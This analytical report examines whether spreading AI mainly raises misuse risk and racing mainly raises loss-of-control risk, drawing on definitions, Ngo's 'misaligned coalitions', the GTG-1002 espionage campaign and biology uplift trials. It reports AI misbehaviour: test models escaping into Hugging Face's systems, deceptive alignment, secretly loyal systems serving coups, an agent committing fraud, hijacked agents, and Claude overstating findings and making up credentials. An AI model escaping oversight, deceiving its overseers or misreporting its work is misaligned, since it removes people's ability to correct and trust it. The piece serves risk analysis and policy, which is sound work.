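# Does spreading AI mainly raise misuse risk, and racing mainly raise loss-of-control risk?

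## The claim, its parts and its terms

Governments that want their countries to gain from artificial intelligence (AI) can use money, law and diplomacy to pursue two aims. One is wide adoption, which means getting AI into factories, hospitals, schools and offices at home and persuading other countries to build on the same technology. The other is leadership at the frontier, which means having the most capable systems before any rival does. A common comparison of these strategies holds that spreading AI widely mainly raises the risk that people will misuse it, while racing to build the strongest systems mainly raises the risk that developers will lose control of them. This report calls that claim the mapping.

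*Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes both countries as trying to advance AI and to spread it. American companies build the leading models and Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but American businesses also drive adoption across the economy, and the White House's AI Action Plan treats the shortage of strong American open models as ground lost abroad. Chinese policymakers put most weight on using AI in manufacturing, health care and public services, but some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also talk of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people at nearly all intellectual work. If Chan is right, the two countries differ in emphasis, and a country can run misuse and loss-of-control risks at once.

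### Diffusion and frontier racing

Diffusion is the spread of AI systems to more users, firms and countries, mainly through hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers and people use it over the internet, so the provider can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. An open-weight model has trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese companies have used open weights to enter foreign markets, and Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

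Frontier racing is competition between firms or states to be first to build the most capable AI systems. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* summarises, then disputes, the reasoning behind it, which is that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent strategic advantage, so the only rational course is to go as fast as possible and deny the rival chips and technology. The frontier moves over time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by what models can do, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power. A capability that only the racers have this year may therefore be free to download later, and the length of that delay, the capability lag, links racing to the spread of AI.

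Some writers instead contrast control with diffusion. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) argues that the United States is betting on control and China on diffusion. (He is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which signed an open letter in July 2026 against heavy restrictions on open models.) Control and racing often go together in American policy, but either can occur without the other. A state could guard its models closely without hurrying to build the next one, and DeepSeek and Moonshot compete near the frontier while giving their weights away. If a comparison finds little misuse risk in a frontier race, the reason may therefore be that the models are closely guarded, regardless of how fast they are built.

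### What "adoption" runs together

Figures for the adoption of AI usually count one of two things, and the mapping needs a third.

The most familiar figure is the number of people who use hosted models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a yearly review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Each of those users has a provider that can, at least in principle, notice abuse and stop it.

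Holders of open weights have no such provider. Krikorian points out that a company's power to revoke access comes from its contract with customers, so it does not reach someone who runs a downloaded copy. He cites Mozilla's own estimate that open models now do about a third of the world's AI work, and counts two million of them on Hugging Face. He takes this as a reason to doubt that restrictions on American models would achieve much. A supporter of the mapping can take the same facts as a reason to worry about diffusion.

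Neither figure measures how many people have become able to do something dangerous. That number depends on uplift, which is how much having the AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. According to Chan, Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. This is diffusion, but it brings nobody closer to a weapon. Conversely, one open release of a model that could guide a novice through a dangerous task might barely change the adoption statistics, yet make many more people capable of causing harm. Misuse also depends on what people choose to do with a model. Krikorian observes that two developers can take an identical open model and one can build a scam-call operation while the other builds a nurse-advice line.

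### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person or group uses AI to cause harm intentionally, for example by committing fraud, launching a cyberattack or making a weapon. Some writers define it more broadly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes "malicious or incautious actors" who cause catastrophe "deliberately or accidentally". Under this definition, a laboratory that causes a catastrophe through carelessness has misused AI. Spreading AI therefore appears to raise misuse risk more than it does under the narrower definition, which treats harm from carelessness as an accident.

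An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a harmless case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game and always left the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin. Nobody lost control of that agent. Misalignment is one cause of loss of control, but it can exist for years without causing it.

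Loss of control is a state in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop it. Official definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not they can regain it. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, uses a stricter definition, in which one or more systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The 2026 edition changed the last condition, so that regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. Neither industry nor researchers have agreed on a definition, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for one in AI and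 other safety-critical industries and found none.

Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on the wording of the definition. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The economist Kenneth Rogoff wrote that August, in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, that the breach went undetected for days and did no serious harm. Under the European wording this was arguably a brief loss of control, since nobody could correct behaviour that nobody had noticed. Under the International AI Safety Report's wording it was not, because nothing in Rogoff's account suggests that recovery was extremely costly. A comparison of strategies that counts loss-of-control incidents therefore needs to state which definition it uses.

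### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio's 2025 edition divides loss of control into two kinds. In active loss of control, the AI system works against oversight, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. It may do this because it was designed or instructed to, or because it is misaligned. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to the system and then either can't check them properly, because they are too opaque, complex or fast, or stop checking because they trust the system so much. Research on automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's recommendations, gives this worry some support. Competition also contributes, because a company or government may delegate more than it otherwise would in order to keep up with a rival.

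The 2026 edition keeps the division but moves it to a footnote and devotes the section to active scenarios. In the footnote, Bengio and colleagues describe passive loss of control as the case in which "the broad adoption of AI systems undermines human control through over-reliance". A later paper, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), uses the same division but examines only unintended active loss of control by systems that seek power, on the ground that a system that resists correction is the hardest to recover from.

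The mapping depends heavily on which of these meanings a speaker has in mind. If passive loss of control counts, wide adoption is one of its causes by definition, so the claim that diffusion mainly raises misuse risk is doubtful even before considering the evidence. The mapping is most plausible if loss of control means only the active kind. Deployment still plays a part there, because Bengio and colleagues say active loss of control requires a capable system, a tendency to use its capabilities against human control, and a setting in which it has, or can gain, the access to do harm. Active loss of control that someone orders on purpose also looks like misuse, and whether the two risks can be told apart at all needs separate treatment.

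### The four premises and the grid

Set out as an argument, the mapping has three premises and a conclusion that serves as a premise for policy.

1. Diffusion multiplies the people who could misuse AI.
2. Racing cuts the care that developers take over the most capable systems.
3. The cross-effects are small. Racing adds little to misuse risk, and diffusion adds little to loss-of-control risk.
4. So choosing a strategy means choosing a risk.

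Many people who disagree about AI policy would accept premises 1 and 2, which establish only that each strategy has a drawback. Premise 3 is needed to turn those drawbacks into a choice between dangers, and premise 4 adds the assumption that no option open to a government lowers both risks. The grid below shows the mapping's claim for each of the four combinations.

| | Misuse risk | Loss-of-control risk |
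|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Main effect: more people have AI that could help them do harm (premise 1) | Cross-effect: more organisations run capable systems and hand decisions to them; small, according to premise 3 |
| Frontier racing | Cross-effect: dangerous capabilities appear sooner and may then spread; small, according to premise 3 | Main effect: less time and money go into making the strongest systems safe (premise 2) |

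The word "mainly" can be read in two ways. Along the rows of the grid, the mapping means that diffusion adds more to misuse risk than to loss-of-control risk, and that racing does the reverse. Down the columns, it means that diffusion adds more to misuse risk than racing does, and that racing adds more to loss-of-control risk than diffusion does. One reading can be true while the other is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that diffusion adds 3 units to misuse risk and 1 to loss-of-control risk, and that racing adds 4 and 6. The mapping then holds along the rows, but racing adds more to both risks, so a government that chose diffusion over racing would not be trading one risk for the other.

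The choice between strategies depends on the columns, because they show which strategy leaves a country with less of each danger. They are also easier to fill in. Comparing along a row requires a common unit for, say, a wave of fraud and an AI system that nobody can switch off, and so requires deciding how to weigh the two risks.

### Where the parts come from

There is no known published statement of the whole claim with all four premises. The claim is a reconstruction from pieces that different people have put forward, often for other purposes.

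Rogoff's column comes closest to discussing the two dangers together. He argues that safety becomes secondary as the United States and China prioritize speed in their race (premise 2), and that the spread of open models makes it a matter of time before rogue states and terrorist groups try to use them for weapons (premise 1). But he writes that the spread of open models "compounds the problem", so he sees the dangers as cumulative. He also doesn't present spreading and racing as alternative strategies, since he describes both countries as locked in the same arms race, one with mostly proprietary models and the other with open ones. He ends the column, which The Korea Times carried in full, by calling for international cooperation modeled on nuclear arms control.

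Other writers address only one premise. The case for premise 1 goes back at least to 2023, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Krikorian recounts the argument in order to reject it. For premise 2, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that racing puts governments under pressure to cut corners on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* supports the same premise with an economic model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the conditional risk of catastrophe rises. The model assumes the trade-off between speed and safety, so it cannot show how strong the trade-off is in real laboratories.

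*The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a claim close to premise 4. It argues that an organisation that mainly fears misuse, and believes itself more responsible than its competitors, has reason to race, and that its racing makes accidents more likely. The mapping includes the same two risks but leaves out this motive for racing.

Premise 3 has the least support. A RAND model of the race to AGI includes both misuse by non-experts and uncontrolled AGI among the dangers of acceleration. The World Internet Conference report almost reverses the mapping. It links greater capability to lower barriers to high-risk activity, and deeper adoption to risk in the everyday operations of organisations. Neither source backs these claims with measurements, but they are enough to show that premise 3 needs its own argument.

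The grid has a precedent in Barnett and Scher, who rate four scenarios for the coming years against several risks. They rate a US government project that races for AI dominance "high" for loss of control and "low" for misuse, which fits the mapping. But the reasons they list for that project are central control over safeguards and limited spread, which come from government ownership and secrecy. When private companies race under light regulation and release capable models openly, both ratings are high. An internationally agreed halt to frontier development gets "low" for both, which contradicts premise 4 if such a halt is achievable. Barnett and Scher favour a halt but concede that it would be difficult to implement. The ratings are their own judgements, and the institute they work for regards loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI soon. Their table has no row for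 a country that spreads AI widely and stays out of the race, so it does not test the diffusion half of the mapping.

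## Telling misuse from loss of control

Linking the spread of AI mainly to misuse and racing mainly to loss of control works only if the two risks are separate. They overlap when a person orders an AI system to escape oversight, and how much they overlap elsewhere depends on what distinguishes them.

### The test of intention

Most writers separate misuse from loss of control by asking who wanted the harm. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes the usual categories before criticising them. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has nearly the same test, based on who or what bears primary responsibility.

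The most careful version of this distinction comes from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Shah, Irpan and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, and misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm that the developer did not intend. "Knowingly" here includes cases where a model has come to believe a harmful action is good. If the system does not realise it is causing harm, they call the event a mistake, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

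This test separates misuse from misalignment, but the mapping requires separating misuse from loss of control. Neither the European definition of loss of control nor the International AI Safety Report's depends on anyone's intention. Intention and control are therefore separate questions, and an event can be misuse, loss of control, both or neither.

Carter Musheno distinguishes dangerous models from misaligned ones in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In Musheno's account, a model that obediently helps a malicious user can be dangerous without being misaligned, while one that breaks a rule in trying to be helpful can be misaligned but harmless. Musheno adds that danger depends on the actor as well as the model. A novice who learns about uranium enrichment from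 a model still has no centrifuges, but the same explanation may be the one thing a well-equipped state programme lacks.

Musheno's distinction is sound, so we learn little about one property by testing for the other. But properties that vary independently can still combine in a single event. According to CSIS, they combine when an autonomous model carries out large parts of a harmful task in pursuit of goals its operators did not intend. CSIS cites the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face as an early example.

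### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

Richard Ngo goes further and proposes that people working on AI risk stop using the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He made the proposal in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk that he offered as a provocation and that draws on his research at OpenAI.

1. AI systems are turning from tools that people operate into agents that act alone. Misusing one will come to mean telling it to go off and do something.
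2. After that instruction, a harmful run looks much the same whether a person ordered it or the agent decided on it. Only the very beginning differs.
3. The technical work against misuse and against misalignment overlaps heavily, so engineers gain little by separating them.
4. For governance, the important facts are which actors are involved and how large they are, so policymakers gain little either.

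Ngo supports the third step by pairing misalignment problems with similar misuse problems. Developers worried about misalignment monitor what the AI does, and those worried about misuse monitor what users do with it, using many of the same tools. Checking whether a model is deceptively aligned (well behaved until it switches to other aims) resembles checking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted, because in both cases some input would drastically change the model's behaviour. AI systems that pass each other harmful messages pose a problem like jailbreaking, in which a person gets a model to ignore its safety rules.

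Ngo uses biological weapons to illustrate the fourth step. People usually treat them as a misuse problem in which terrorists exploit an open model, and this suggests restricting open models. But Ngo thinks that states have probably built most of the worst ones. States will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so someone who fears states might want more open models for defence. The threat from a misaligned system also depends on its setting, and differs between a system on one server in the Bahamas, one that a company has deployed to a million people, and one that runs throughout a major military.

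Ngo's replacement is the "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. He argues that we usually don't need to know whether the people or the AIs are in charge. The idea especially suits a scenario in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which someone makes AI systems secretly loyal to one person or small group, and the systems pretend to serve the law while advancing that group's interests. An official who discovered such systems in a ministry would need to contain them before finding out who had given the orders.

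According to Ngo, people who fear small coalitions worry about decentralisation, and people who fear large ones worry about centralisation. This is close to a rival version of the mapping, in which diffusion empowers small coalitions and a closely guarded frontier race empowers large ones. Either kind of coalition could include AIs that its human members no longer control, so loss of control would not be specific to either strategy. Ngo admits that he has no clear classification of coalitions, and the link between racing and large coalitions weakens when racers publish their weights.

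Because the definition requires an attempt to gain power, it also leaves out a careless company whose product fails and a society that hands over decisions until it can't take them back.

### Four hard cases

The proposal is easier to judge on cases where the test of intention gives an awkward answer.

Suppose a user asks an agent to make money, intending it to do so lawfully, and it commits fraud. This is not misuse. It is misalignment if the agent knew that its developer would object, and a mistake if it did not. It is probably not loss of control if the user can still switch the agent off. The first scenario in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) is a case of this kind. Krook adds that an agent with a payment card can use gig-work platforms to hire people who don't know they are helping with a crime. A user who suspects fraud and leaves the agent running is closer to misuse, and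 one who chose the agent because it cheats is misusing it.

In another case, a terrorist starts an agent that keeps running after his arrest. Everything it does serves his intention, so this is misuse throughout. If the agent runs on a provider's servers, the provider can shut it down. If it runs from downloaded weights on machines nobody has located, nobody can stop it, and the event has also become loss of control. Loss of control can therefore follow from misuse without any misalignment between the agent and its user. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a similar possibility without a crime, in which an agent's owner dies and the agent carries on.

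A company that ships an agent it knows to be unreliable does not intend harm but can foresee it. The forum post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that neither label fits such conduct. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the harm, and "misuse" suggests a villain who sought it, but the post says most people who create grave risks accept a danger to others for their own benefit. Barnett and Scher's broad definition of misuse would cover the company, but the narrower one would not. Grace describes a slower case, in which Bob buys a business-planning AI to rescue his firm, although he suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years. The resulting disaster satisfies the AI's strange values, but it happens because Bob and people like him chose it, so it requires both a misuser and a misaligned AI.

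In the last case, an outsider hijacks someone else's agent. Bengio and colleagues note that such attacks are particularly hard to defend against, because the malicious instructions arrive in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls. The same attack is misuse by the outsider and, under the European wording, loss of control for the owner, who cannot steer a system they are responsible for while the hijacking lasts.

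### The GTG-1002 campaign

We can test Ngo's first two steps against a real operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, labelled GTG-1002, that used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly thirty organisations and broke into a handful.

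Human operators chose the targets. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while the operators approved the important steps, including the move from reconnaissance to attack and the final choice of what to steal. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one sequence in its report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

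Judged by intention, this was misuse, and the operators had not lost control of their agents. The campaign supports Ngo's first step, because misusing the system largely meant delegating to it. It only partly supports the second, because the operators stayed involved after their opening instruction. They had to check Claude's results, since it sometimes overstated its findings or made up credentials. A more reliable agent would need less checking, so Ngo's description may fit later campaigns better. The percentages are Anthropic's estimates, and the company could see only the use of its own model.

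### Who can be deterred, who can stop it, and when it ends

If later campaigns look the way Ngo expects, the distinction will be less useful to an engineer watching an attack in progress, but it will still affect what anyone can do before and after the attack. The table applies three practical questions to the five cases.

| Case | Whom a penalty could deter | Who could stop the agent | What would end the harm |
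|---|---|---|---|
| Money-making agent commits fraud | The user and developer, if the law punishes carelessness | The user, on noticing | Switching the agent off |
| Agent continues after a terrorist's arrest | The terrorist, before starting it | The provider of a hosted model; perhaps nobody for a downloaded one | Finding the machines, or the agent's running out of money |
| Company ships an unreliable agent | The company | The company, if it hosts the agent | Withdrawing or repairing the product |
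| Outsider hijacks an agent | The outsider | The owner, on noticing | Regaining the agent and undoing its actions |
| GTG-1002 | The operators, though a state backed them | The operators, or Anthropic by closing accounts | Closing accounts and removing the intruders' access |

Deterrence requires someone who can foresee a penalty and wants to avoid it. Misuse always involves such a person, though the police can't always reach them. When an agent commits a crime that nobody ordered, the law may find no one to blame. Krook explains that an AI has no legal personhood and cannot form criminal intent, while its user and developer can each say they did not foresee what it would do. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes the same "liability gap" and predicts that it will widen as agents become more autonomous. To narrow the gap, Krook would make users liable for commonly known risks without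 proof of intent, and keep offences that require intent for people who knowingly bypass an agent's guardrails. Such a law could hold reckless companies and careless users liable, but it could not deter the agent, so any deterrence has to act on people earlier in the chain.

The ways to stop harm also differ, and here Shah and colleagues at DeepMind disagree directly with Ngo. They separate misuse from misalignment because they think hostile people and hostile AI require significantly different defences. To prevent misuse, they would keep dangerous capabilities away from the wrong people by vetting users, restricting access and guarding model weights. To address misalignment, they would improve the oversight that shapes the model in training, then treat the finished model as an untrusted insider.

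Their own lists partly support Ngo's view, since monitoring and access control appear for both risks. But vetting users doesn't stop a model from misbehaving with honest ones. A provider can close a malicious customer's account, but it may have to withdraw a misaligned model from everyone. There is also some evidence that a single change can lower one risk and raise the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests that making a very capable system less agentic would reduce the risk from misalignment but increase the risk from misuse, because a system that does not act on its own can't decide to resist a harmful user. This tradeoff would be hard to see if we counted only misaligned coalitions.

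When the harm ends is the weakest basis for a firm boundary. *The Loss of Control Playbook* ranks loss-of-control events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. Its scale runs from deviations that people can contain fairly easily, through bounded losses of control that they can contain at great cost, to strict ones that are permanent. A person who misuses AI can give up, succeed, run out of money or go to prison, while a system outside anyone's control has no such stopping point. But harm from misuse can persist too. Evidence in the GTG-1002 case suggests that the attackers passed their access on to other teams, so closing the accounts would not by itself have removed the intruders. A deliberately released pathogen would keep spreading whatever happened to the person who released it.

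Ngo is right that intention is a poor guide to what an attack will look like, and that engineers working on misuse and on loss of control may build much the same monitoring system. But he has not shown that intention and control are useless to a court, a police force or a provider deciding what to switch off. Shah and colleagues say their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. In one of their examples, a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, and they would respond with defences against both misuse and misalignment.

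### What a boundary of degree leaves of the mapping

If the boundary is a matter of degree, it matters which kinds of loss of control are close to misuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. Four help here: intent, whether people, AI or both cause the harm, whether one agent or many are involved, and whether the causes form a linear chain or feed back on one another.

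Chin classes attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as intentional and caused by humans. Sudden loss of control, in which one very capable AI takes over, is classed as caused by AI and either intentional or unintentional. The two risks have the same entries on the other five dimensions. Cyberattacks fall between them because they are intentional but people or AI could carry them out. A cyberattack that a person orders and an AI performs therefore has the same profile as a sudden loss of control that somebody intends. Gradual loss of control, by contrast, is unintentional and involves many agents, and its causes feed back on one another as a society comes to depend on AI. Chin concedes that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and the entries are judgements rather than measurements.

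Gradual loss of control, which is close to the passive kind, is easy to tell from misuse. But the claim that spreading AI mainly raises misuse risk and racing mainly raises loss-of-control risk is most plausible when it covers only active loss of control, which is harder to tell from misuse.

Overlap also affects premise 3, the claim that the cross-effects are small. Suppose, with invented figures, that diffusion leads to ten serious events, of which seven are misuse alone, two are both misuse and loss of control, and one is loss of control alone. Misuse then accounts for nine events and loss of control for three, as the mapping predicts. If more of the offenders use agents they cannot recall, so that four of the seven become both, misuse still accounts for nine events but loss of control now accounts for seven, even though nobody's intentions have changed and diffusion has caused no additional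 events.

Premises 1 and 2 hold wherever the line between misuse and loss of control is drawn, since more people can misuse AI when more people have it, and developers in a hurry may take less care. The mapping is also still useful for clear cases, such as a swindler who drafts letters with a chatbot or a model that resists correction inside its developer's laboratory. It becomes less useful as more misuse consists of setting agents loose, because each such event can fall in both columns of the grid. A government comparing strategies should therefore ask of every event whether somebody intended the harm and whether anyone could still stop the system, and count it under both risks if the harm was intended and nobody could stop it.

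## How the spread of AI raises misuse risk

Premise 1, that spreading AI multiplies the people who could misuse it, has the widest support of any part of the mapping. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) goes further, arguing that AI assistants could give orders of magnitude more people the skills for bioterrorism and would therefore raise the risk by orders of magnitude. But the number of people with the skills can grow much faster than the harm, because harm also depends on how many of them want to attack anyone, what else they lack, and how well their targets have prepared.

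### Why dangerous capabilities get cheaper

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning whichever systems are the most capable at the time, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so few developers can compete at the frontier and a government can keep track of them. But once somebody has reached a given level of capability, the cost of matching it falls dramatically. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem because an attacker needs only a model good enough for the attack.

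Toner asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

AI gets cheaper because developers learn to train models with less computation and because chips improve. People who download finished weights pay nothing for the training. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, writes that training a model costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while adapting a finished one is relatively inexpensive and the cheapest models run on ordinary laptops. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

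The capability lag is shorter for people with better hardware. Rescorla notes that the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight models, have historically trailed the leaders by about six months to a year. A more recent case suggests a lag of about five months in cyber ability. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November 2026, and Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that it scored only three points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic had published the system card for Mythos 5 in June. One benchmark is weak evidence, though, and in August *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cited an American and British government analysis that rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind.

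A released model does not reach everyone at once. Webster points out that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. States, companies and well-funded criminals can afford that, but a lone attacker would have to rent the computing power or wait for a smaller model to catch up.

When people download a model and run it themselves, no provider monitors how they use it. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 spying campaign through such monitoring. Users of open weights can also remove the safeguards, as Hall (2026) explains in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Safeguards on hosted models are imperfect too, and Rescorla calls them modestly effective and describes a continuing arms race between the people who build them and those who get around them.

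### What a thousand times more users adds

We can write the harm that diffusion adds in a year as a product of four quantities:

expected added harm = people with access × chance that one of them makes an attempt × uplift × harm per success

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a similar breakdown for catastrophic terrorism, with an attempt rate, a success rate and a severity. It also allows that AI might raise the attempt rate, which the formula above does not. A person who expected to fail may decide to try once a model makes success look possible. To include that effect, we would multiply attempts by success rate both with and without AI, and take the difference.

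A government may care more about whether a catastrophe happens at all than about how many happen on average. Suppose each of the N people with access has the same chance, q, of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, where q is the chance of attempting one multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

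Every number in the next table is invented. The table assumes that no attempt succeeds without AI, that one user in 100,000 makes an attempt each year, that two attempts in 100 succeed with AI, and that each success kills 1,000 people. The value of q is therefore two in ten million.

| Invented example | 10,000 users | 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 100 |
| Successes per year | 0.002 | 2 |
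| Expected deaths per year | 2 | 2,000 |
| Chance of at least one success in a year | 0.2% | 86% |

Expected deaths rise a thousandfold, in proportion to the number of users. The chance of at least one success rises about 430-fold, because a probability cannot go above 100 percent. For a pandemic, which one attacker could start, the smaller increase may be more relevant.

The thousandfold increase in deaths also depends on the new users being just like the old ones. If the model is useless to anyone without a laboratory, and all of the original 10,000 users have one but only one in 50 of the newcomers does, expected deaths rise from 2 to about 42, roughly 21 times as many. The increase could also exceed a thousandfold. If the first 10,000 users were vetted researchers, of whom one in ten million would attempt an attack, they would cause 0.02 expected deaths a year. Opening the model to the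 10 million people in the table would multiply that figure by 100,000.

The spread of AI does the most damage when it gives people who are willing to cause mass harm an ability that only people unwilling to cause it had before. Adding customers to a chatbot that already has hundreds of millions may do little damage.

Independence between attackers is a strong assumption too. Everyone who uses the same model gets the same mistakes, so a flaw in its advice can make many attackers fail together, and a better version can remove the flaw for all of them on the same day. The formula also cannot include harms that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central limitation of current risk analysis.

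### Biology: large gains on the computer, small ones in the laboratory

Researchers have measured uplift more carefully in biology than anywhere else. Most early results were null. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise in which 15 groups playing attackers made plans using either a language model and the web or the web alone, with no significant difference between the two conditions. A 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 experts also found no significant uplift. In 2025, Anthropic's uplift ratios were 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's trials of this kind involved very few people and scored their work on the problem of acquiring a weapon, so they provide little evidence of whether anyone could have made one.

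*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of work done on a computer. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on problems from eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use leading models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. Almost 90 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

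A fourfold gain can still leave novices with a low level of skill. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22 percent on one test of laboratory troubleshooting, and novices with AI averaged 28 percent. The latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 percent. The novices were evidently not getting the best out of the models, and Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across several of their task sets.

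The strongest evidence about physical work comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial gave 77 of them the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

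Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but that difference fell just short of significance. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

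The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this type by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI hinders people) to 2.62. For the core sequence they estimated 1.32, which would raise the internet group's 6.6 percent success rate by about two percentage points.

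The trial measured only one factor in the risk calculation, and its conditions were in some respects easier than a real attacker's. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But the participants were students, not people who had devoted years to a cause. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this literature, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. There are fewer such people, but they may add more to the risk than a much larger number of novices.

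Researchers now disagree about whether the null result will last. Many readers took it as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by doing. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, focusing on a planning step done entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 participants in the AI group as getting this step right, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 went on to use a combination that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was 41 percent, against 21 percent on the original count. Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the explanation for the null result.

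Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift, which is reasonable, but nobody has published such a trial. They also acknowledge that a person who fails at planning might have failed at the lab work too.

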